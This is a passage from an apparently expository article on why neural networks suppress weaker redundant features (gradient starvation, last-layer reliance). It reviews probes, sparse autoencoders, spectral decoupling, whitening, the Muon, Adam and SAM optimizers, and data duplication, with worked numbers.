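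Comparing whole representations can also be misleading, as Hermann and Lampinen had already found. In the later experiments, two networks that computed the same pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

Weak representation can also affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of these networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted independently and equally well. When both features were unreliable, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers increasingly preferred the easy one, probably because reliable features disagree less often, so fewer examples push the classifier to learn both.

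The logistic regression example from the discussion of gradient starvation suggests how large this effect could be. In that example, each feature's share of the logit was proportional to the square of its strength. Strength corresponds to d/2 here, so the shares would be proportional to the variance explained. If one feature explains 50% of the variance and a fully redundant one explains 5%, a new last layer trained from zero would get about 91% of its logit from the first and 9% from the second. If it were 99% confident with both features present, it would give the right answer a probability of 60% with the weaker feature alone. So even when a network has learned two features equally well, a new last layer trained on its representation can rely mostly on one of them.

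Sparse autoencoders find features that nobody has chosen in advance. They describe each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann warned that this method would also favour high-variance features, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction. Researchers have since found several ways that sparse autoencoders miss features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. Each kind of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them the most common ones. The missing directions were rare but as strong as the others when active, so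 this result applies more to features like headlights that are often out of view than to features that are always weak. On a real language model, autoencoders with partly random components did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, including 0.69 versus 0.72 on how well individual directions matched known concepts, so autoencoders, like probes, need a random baseline.

An autoencoder can also miss a weak feature with little effect on its overall score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large activations can put up to 99.9% of a language model's variance in one direction. In one case, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the other directions by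 up to 33.9%.

Some features are hard to find because they are spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers reasoning that always comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait", but varies in phrasing and structure. It proves that, in an idealized model, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty preserves the cue, while recovery of the varied part shrinks exponentially with its number of dimensions. If one of two redundant features occupies a single direction and the other occupies many, the first could likewise be preserved while the second is mostly lost. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds that language models may pack features so densely that standard autoencoders cannot separate them, because they decode linearly.

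Altering a network's activations gives better evidence than probing that the network uses a feature, but only for features researchers have already found. Lampinen and colleagues also note that a strong change to one feature can mask the effect of another. If an experimenter makes the signal for wheels strong enough to determine the answer, windows will seem to have no influence, even if the network normally uses both.

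### Low decodability and lack of use

The hard digit feature had low variance, but it was decodable and the network used it. Huang and Chang's experiment showed that low decodability doesn't imply lack of use either. Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting it with the key gives the result of the corresponding step in the ordinary calculation. The system uses the information throughout, but an ordinary probe without the key would find nothing. The example shows what is possible in principle, not how networks usually work, and homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes.

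In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) describe the reverse case, a decodable feature that the network does not use. They trained a small autoencoder to compress 16 numbers into 4 and reconstruct them. Each number was nonzero in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others. In the main experiments, two of the numbers, A and B, pushed the compressed state in opposite directions. After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, the researchers added a penalty on the output for B.

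With the encoder (the part that compresses the inputs) frozen, the penalty reduced this output's AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.504, close to guessing, but a linear probe on the compressed state still reached 0.867. B's signal had mostly fallen below the threshold at which the ReLU output responds. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, to its earlier value raised the output's AUROC to 0.820. As with last-layer retraining, a small change at the output recovered much of the neglected feature.

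The result was different when the encoder could change too. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe, a more flexible probe made of decision trees, and the tree probe after the researchers added a little noise to the compressed state.

| Training | Size of B's effect on the compressed state | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on B, encoder frozen | 0.2 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
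| Penalty on B, encoder trained | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Encoder frozen at first, then trained on all outputs except B | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, but with B set to zero in the later training inputs | 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

With a trained encoder, the linear probe performed close to chance, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The tree probe could still detect B, but only without noise. The remaining signal was therefore very faint, and a researcher's conclusion about it would have depended on the probe.

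The third row shows that the network can lose a feature without any pressure on that feature's own output. B was unrelated to the other 15 numbers, so its effect on the compressed state only disturbed their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues show that, for a fixed linear decoder, this disturbance adds

(σ²/n) · |Uv|²

to the loss, where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, v is B's effect on the compressed state and U contains the decoder's weights for the other outputs. The network can reduce this loss by shrinking v. When B was always zero in training, it caused no disturbance, and its effect on the compressed state did not shrink.

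This may help explain why features unrelated to the label became less decodable in Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers. It fits redundant features less naturally, because if shape and colour match in every training picture, shape does not vary independently and so does not add noise in the same way. Samanta and colleagues also trained the network to silence B, whereas ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using shape. Their experiment shows that training can hide a feature at the output or nearly remove it from the activations, but not how often ordinary training does either.

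Hermann and Lampinen used linear probes, so the drop they found in shape's decodability in AlexNet shows only that shape became harder to read linearly in the upper layers. A more flexible probe might have recovered more of it, but that probe would also have to be tested on the untrained network for comparison.

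## Whether training can be changed so that every feature is learned

Each explanation of suppression suggests a way to prevent it. If suppression occurs because the error signal vanishes, preserving the signal should make the suppressed feature more decodable. If the last layer causes suppression, a change in training might alter which feature the network uses while probes still decode both features as well as before. If a feature's availability determines whether it is suppressed, the outcome should depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because optimizers differ in how far they let a strong feature outgrow a weak one. Researchers have tried changing the loss, the optimizer and the training data, and their results help test these explanations.

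### Penalizing the logits

Spectral decoupling is the penalty that produced a curved boundary in the two-moons experiment. *Gradient Starvation* derives it by asking what goes wrong with weight decay. In a very wide network with weight decay of size c, the value of y·f for training example i ends up at

yᵢ·fᵢ = (1/c) × the sum of Kᵢₖ·qₖ over all examples k,

where Kᵢₖ measures how much examples i and k have in common, with strong features counting most. The network's confidence about one photograph therefore depends on its remaining error on every other photograph that shares a strong feature with it. Through this coupling, one feature can starve another.

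Spectral decoupling drops weight decay and adds (c/2)·f² to the loss of each example. The derivative of an example's loss with respect to y·f is then −q + c·(y·f). If the network has enough parameters to set every logit separately, training ends where this derivative is zero for each example:

yᵢ·fᵢ = qᵢ / c.

K no longer appears, so the final value of y·f for one example doesn't depend on the other examples. For c = 0.01, y·f settles at about 3.36 on every training example, which corresponds to 96.6% confidence. Making one feature stronger no longer reduces the network's final response to another.

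The uncoupling is less complete during training. The paper proves it for auxiliary variables, one per example, that end up equal to the errors q. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, so each example's logit still changes at a rate that depends on K, and weak features are still slow to learn.

The penalty also doesn't correct the imbalance between features that always occur together in the same proportions. In the logistic regression example with x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y, the penalty depends only on the total logit, so both weights still grow in the ratio 2 to 1. Training stops at a total logit of 3.36, of which the weaker feature supplies 0.67. Using that feature alone, the model gives the right answer a probability of 66%, compared with 71.5% after ordinary training to 99% confidence.

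The penalty can even remove a feature. Suppose every photograph of a car shows the wheels and some also show the headlights. A linear model can give all of them the same logit only if its weight on the headlights is zero. The penalty would be more promising if some photographs showed only the headlights, because the model would then need a weight on the headlights to give those photographs the same logit as the others.

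*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) connects the penalty to whitening, an older technique that rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. In a linear model, penalizing squared logits is the same as whitening the data and then applying ordinary weight decay. Weight decay normally favors features with large values, because the model can use them with smaller weights, and whitening removes that advantage.

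Their main theorem covers a classifier that separates whitened training data with the widest possible margin. The data contain two informative features and many noise coordinates. The first feature is the label y plus a little noise. The second is a cue that matches y in only some examples, plus a little noise, all multiplied by a constant. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the cue matches y in 90% of examples, the theorem's formula makes the first feature's contribution about 46 times the second's, whatever the constant. As the match approaches 100%, the two contributions become equal. Whitening can therefore balance two redundant features even if one is much larger, as long as each has some noise of its own. Without that noise, the two features form a single direction, as in the logistic regression example, so whitening cannot rescale one relative to the other.

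### Results with the penalty

In the 2020 image experiments in *Gradient Starvation*, the penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images (92.8% without it and 92.9% with it), but raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on images that the researchers had altered slightly to cause errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.5% on ordinary images and from 14.3% to 24.9% on altered ones. The penalty made the networks more resistant to these alterations, but the results don't show which features, if any, the networks gained.

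A test with coloured digits is more informative. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data, 80% in the other part, and only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test data. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on grey digits.

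The network trained with the penalty still learned the colours. Given only the colour, both networks' predictions matched the training data, but only the network trained without the penalty was completely confident. When a digit was also present, the penalised network's response to the digit usually outweighed its response to the colour.

This would be a bad trade-off if both features were genuine, because the penalized network scored 70.0% on its training data, where following colour alone would have scored between 80% and 90%. The network had gone from relying too much on colour to relying on it too little. The researchers also used the test data to choose the size of the penalty, and they present the result only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network uses.

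On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The improvement required a variant of the penalty that pulls each class's logits towards a chosen value instead of zero. This variant has four settings to tune.

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) had similar trouble with tuning in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*. They trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue images and added small square cutouts to 25% of the benign training images but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had cutouts and no benign image did. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with spectral decoupling, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on images that all had cutouts. The simple penalty gave no improvement. Only the four-setting variant helped,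 and only after extensive tuning on the test set. Small changes to its settings removed much of the benefit.

Spectral decoupling, a simple penalty, did better against subtler differences between scanners and hospitals. The researchers report gains of up to 9.5 percentage points on data from outside sources across their prostate cancer and COVID-19 experiments. However, they switched off weight decay whenever they used spectral decoupling in the prostate networks, which could explain part of the gain there. Izmailov and colleagues had found that features trained without weight decay were often as good as those trained with it, or better.

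None of these experiments tests whether a probe can read the neglected feature better after training with the penalty. The best evidence is indirect. *Deep Attention Reweighting* found that retraining the last layer works better on networks trained with the penalty from the start, which suggests that the penalty also changes the earlier layers.

### How the optimizer sets the order of learning

The theory of linear networks shows most clearly how an optimizer affects the order of learning. Consider a linear network with two layers and several outputs, trained with squared error on inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into singular directions, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength s. Let a be the amount of a direction that the network has learned so far. *From Parallel to Sequential*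 (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) restates a 2014 result that, with suitable units of time, gradient descent gives

a′ = a(s − a).

At first a grows exponentially at the rate s, and then it levels off at s. If a starts at a₀, the direction is half learned at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/s. With a₀ = 0.001, a direction of strength 4 is half learned at about time 2.1, and one of strength 1 at about time 6.9. When the network has learned half of the strong direction, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one.

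Muon, a newer optimizer, removes most of this difference. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and replaces it with one that has the same singular directions, all with the same size. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), Muon has become one of the default choices for training language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Theorists usually study spectral descent, an idealized version without momentum (a running average of past gradients). In the same linear network, it gives

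a′ = √a until a reaches s.

The rate no longer depends on s, so both directions grow together. Each finishes at time 2(√s − √a₀), which is earlier for the weak direction because its s is smaller.

Small batches partly restore the old order. Jacobs and Burkholz attribute this to noise in each gradient. Spectral descent keeps only the sign of the error along each direction, so without noise, errors of 0.4 and 0.1 both become 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average signs are about 0.31 and 0.08, close to the original ratio of 4 to 1. When the gradients are very noisy, the average growth becomes a′ = √a(s − a), after rescaling time.

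| Method, starting from 0.001 | Direction of strength 4 | Direction of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, half learned | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Spectral descent, half learned | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Spectral descent, fully learned | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Spectral descent with very noisy gradients, half learned | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The units of time differ between methods, so only the comparison between the two directions is meaningful. With noise, the strong direction is again learned first, but its lead is smaller than under gradient descent. Greater depth widens the lead.

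Jacobs and Burkholz also looked for this effect in practical networks by measuring effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix really uses. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Neither measurement shows which features the networks had learned.

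Each direction in this network has its own target, and its equation doesn't depend on the others. The weak direction would still take 6.9 units of time to learn without the strong one, so learning them in sequence isn't starvation. Features compete only when several of them can reduce the same error.

When we train a linear network with one hidden layer and one output on the earlier features x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y, the gradient for the first layer has only one singular direction, in which the two inputs appear in the ratio 2 to 1. Spectral descent changes the length of this gradient but not its direction, so x₁ still supplies 80% of the logit and x₂ supplies 20%. Muon therefore learns separate directions equally fast, but it does not make the contributions of features that share a direction more equal.

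### A digit and a pixel

In ordinary networks, the choice of optimizer can determine which of two redundant features dominates. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. Either the digit or the pixel was enough to predict the label. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights and then tested it on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit.

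The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches, relied on the digit alone for much of training. At the end, it followed the digit more often than the pixel on the conflicting images. The network trained with Muon began to rely on the pixel earlier and, by the end, followed it more often. When both networks were trained for ten times as long, the SGD network's tendency to follow the digit remained stable.

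Yet linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly in both networks throughout training, so the optimizer had changed how strongly each feature influenced the output without removing either from the representation. This supports the last-layer explanation, at least for this small task and for networks with no pretraining and no exceptions to learn from. An untrained network would be a useful baseline here too.

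Which optimizer learned the digit better also depended on the brightness of the pixel. SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on digits without a pixel when the training pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright. The linear theory predicts this if the digit is the stronger feature when the pixel is dim and the weaker one when it is bright, because SGD favours the stronger feature while Muon learns both at once. The crossover remained when the researchers added the pixel to only 90% or 95% of the training images.

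### Adam compared with gradient descent

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, make a stronger case for Adam. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data in which one coordinate nearly separates the classes and a second helps. They prove that gradient descent turns every unit towards the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. An idealized version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. In one simulation, the gain in test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points, because the first coordinate was already nearly sufficient.

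The difference was larger on images. In one experiment, a coloured patch always indicated whether a handwritten digit was a 0 or one of the other two digits. When the researchers swapped the patch colours in the test set, a network trained with SGD reached 66.6% accuracy and one trained with Adam reached 86%.

They also used Shah and colleagues' images, which each join a digit and a vehicle, but with digits that matched the label only 95% of the time. They report worst-group accuracy in three tests.

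| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joined pictures | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Vehicle only, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Joined pictures, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Training with Adam made the vehicle considerably easier to decode, but the network still hardly used it. Explaining this result adequately requires both an effect on the earlier layers and a last layer that makes little use of what they provide.

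In a further experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam learned one feature better than SGD did and another worse. The inputs were strings of binary digits with a complex feature that always matched the label and a simple one that sometimes didn't. They retrained the last layer to output each feature in turn and measured the correlation between the output and the feature's true value. For the complex feature, the correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. For the simple one, it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam. This is an improvement if the simple feature is spurious, but if both are genuine, Adam has only changed which one is neglected.

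Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could also do worse than SGD in the digit-and-pixel task. The results may disagree because the competing features differed in strength, since a patch of four coloured pixels is probably easier to detect than a single pixel. But the networks and learning rates also differed.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a version of gradient descent designed to find flat minima. At each step, it moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also helps a network learn redundant features, for reasons unrelated to flatness.

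Suppose the last layer adds an easy feature and a hard one, each with a weight of 1, and that the earlier layers respond to them with values of 4y and y. The total y·f is 5, so q is 0.0067 and little training signal remains. SAM's preliminary step reduces the weight on the easy feature most, because that is where the loss rises fastest. With ρ = 0.5, the weights become about 0.51 and 0.88, and y·f falls to 2.94. This has two effects on the gradient for the earlier layers:

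- q rises to 0.050, so the example provides about 7.5 times as much error signal.
- The hard feature's share of that signal grows, because the signal for each feature is multiplied by its weight in the last layer.

The combined effect makes the signal for the hard feature 6.6 times as large and the signal for the easy one 3.9 times as large. SAM thus counteracts starvation directly, by calculating the gradient as if the network were less sure of its answer.

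Springer and colleagues tested the two effects separately in a small network with a straight-line feature and a spiral one, each sufficient to predict the label. Each effect alone helped the network learn the spiral, and the two together matched a simplified version of SAM that shifts only the last layer. This is unusually good evidence for starvation because the researchers changed the training signal without changing the features.

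They then used linear probes to compare SAM with SGD on four image datasets, training and testing the probes on images in which the two features varied independently. The "hard" feature is the one the probes decoded less accurately after SGD, which was gender on CelebA and the background on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Easy feature, probe error with SGD → SAM | Hard feature, probe error with SGD → SAM |
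|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% → 8.7% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% → 7.8% | 21.8% → 19.7% |
| Digit and vehicle | 0.1% → 0.1% | 12.7% → 10.2% |
| Digit and clothing | 5.8% → 0.3% | 11.6% → 10.5% |

SAM made the hard feature more decodable in every dataset and, unlike Adam in the binary experiment, did so without making the easy one less decodable. But the gains are modest, and only half of them fit the word "balanced" in the paper's title. On Waterbirds and on the pictures of digits and clothing, the easy feature improved more than the hard one, so the gap between them widened. SAM also slightly reduced ordinary test error on all four datasets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better representation overall, rather than from less competition between the features. A comparison with networks trained on the hard feature alone would show how much suppression remained.

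### Changing the training data

The most direct way to keep a network learning the other features is to give it more examples whose labels the favoured feature cannot predict. Researchers often do this for spurious features with labels for the rare groups, as in group DRO, but when the features are genuine, usually nobody knows which photographs lack the one the network will favour.

In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) identify such photographs from the network's behaviour early in training. They analyse data in which every example has a weak feature and most also have a strong one. They prove that gradient descent learns the strong feature first, and that early in training the network's outputs separate the examples with this feature from the rest. They prove that SAM also learns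 the strong feature first, but leaves a smaller gap between the two features during this phase.

The method they derive from this works in three steps.

1. Train the network for a few passes through the data.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters according to the network's outputs, and duplicate every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
3. Start again from the original random weights and train on the enlarged dataset.

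On CIFAR-10, the method duplicated about 30% of the images. The duplicated images tended to show small or partly visible objects, while the others showed the whole object clearly. This is consistent with the duplicated images lacking the most convenient feature.

The enlarged dataset reduced test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three other image collections, for both SGD and SAM. Duplicating randomly chosen images helped much less, so longer training alone does not explain the benefit. The result is more relevant to genuine features than most work on remedies, because the test images came from the original distribution and the researchers were not trying to remove any spurious feature.

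However, nobody probed these networks for particular features, so duplicating difficult images could have improved accuracy for other reasons, such as a better fit near the boundary between classes. Duplication also adds no new information. If every photograph that shows wheels also shows headlights, repeating photographs cannot separate the two features. That would require collecting or constructing new images, for example by covering the wheels.

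### Whether suppression is worth preventing

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* and *Gradient Starvation* both suggest that starvation can limit overfitting, provided the dominant feature in the training data is also reliable in the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple solutions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

A calculation with the imperfect cues from earlier shows when this argument holds. Suppose one cue is right 90% of the time and a second, with independent noise, is right 60% of the time. The best weighting is right 90.4% of the time, so the second cue adds less than half a percentage point. Weighting them equally lowers accuracy to 86.1%. Equal weighting beats the first cue alone only if the second is right more than about 70% of the time. If both cues are right 90% of the time, ignoring one lowers accuracy by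 6.5 points. A method that makes a network use all features evenly can therefore do more harm than suppression, depending on how predictive the weaker features are.

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding what its tasks have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations sharing one hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to convert each number to a fixed target. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. The network also gave correct answers for the other 35 when trained with SGD, but when trained with spectral descent it fitted the 14 perfectly and failed on the rest.

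Under gradient descent, a solution that works for many combinations receives a larger gradient, so it is learned faster than solutions that work for only one. Spectral descent removes this advantage by equalizing the gradient sizes. The batches contained one example from each of the 14 combinations, so small-batch noise did not help spectral descent here as it did in Jacobs and Burkholz's linear model.

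The same researchers found a comparable failure in a small transformer that had to count around a cycle in steps of different sizes. It generalized to a step size missing from training when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss, normalized the activations or added the fully connected layers that most transformers have. Both tasks concern shared structure rather than two features that predict the same label, so the results show that a preference for strong directions can be valuable but not that losing a redundant feature is valuable.

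The evidence that suppression lowers accuracy is more direct. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new data when 100% was possible. Nguyen and colleagues' gains on ordinary photographs also support this, and they report that earlier methods for reducing the preference for simple features lowered ordinary test error too, though by less. On CIFAR-10, spectral decoupling made the networks much harder to fool without reducing ordinary accuracy. If starvation had been protecting them from overfitting, relieving it should have reduced that accuracy.

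When features are fully redundant, ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether a network has learned all of them. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates why with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right. Following the arrows does no harm in itself, but training then gives the network no further push to learn chess, and it will fail on a game without arrows.

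Much of the conflict disappears if the aim is to represent every feature rather than use them all equally. A network can keep a cue decodable that predicts the label correctly 60% of the time, even if its last layer gives that cue little weight. If the task changes, a new last layer can raise the weight. By this standard, SAM's results are more encouraging than spectral decoupling's, even though SAM had smaller effects on accuracy. On Waterbirds, SAM made the hard feature, the background, more decodable. A bird classifier should mostly ignore the background, but a landscape classifier would need it.
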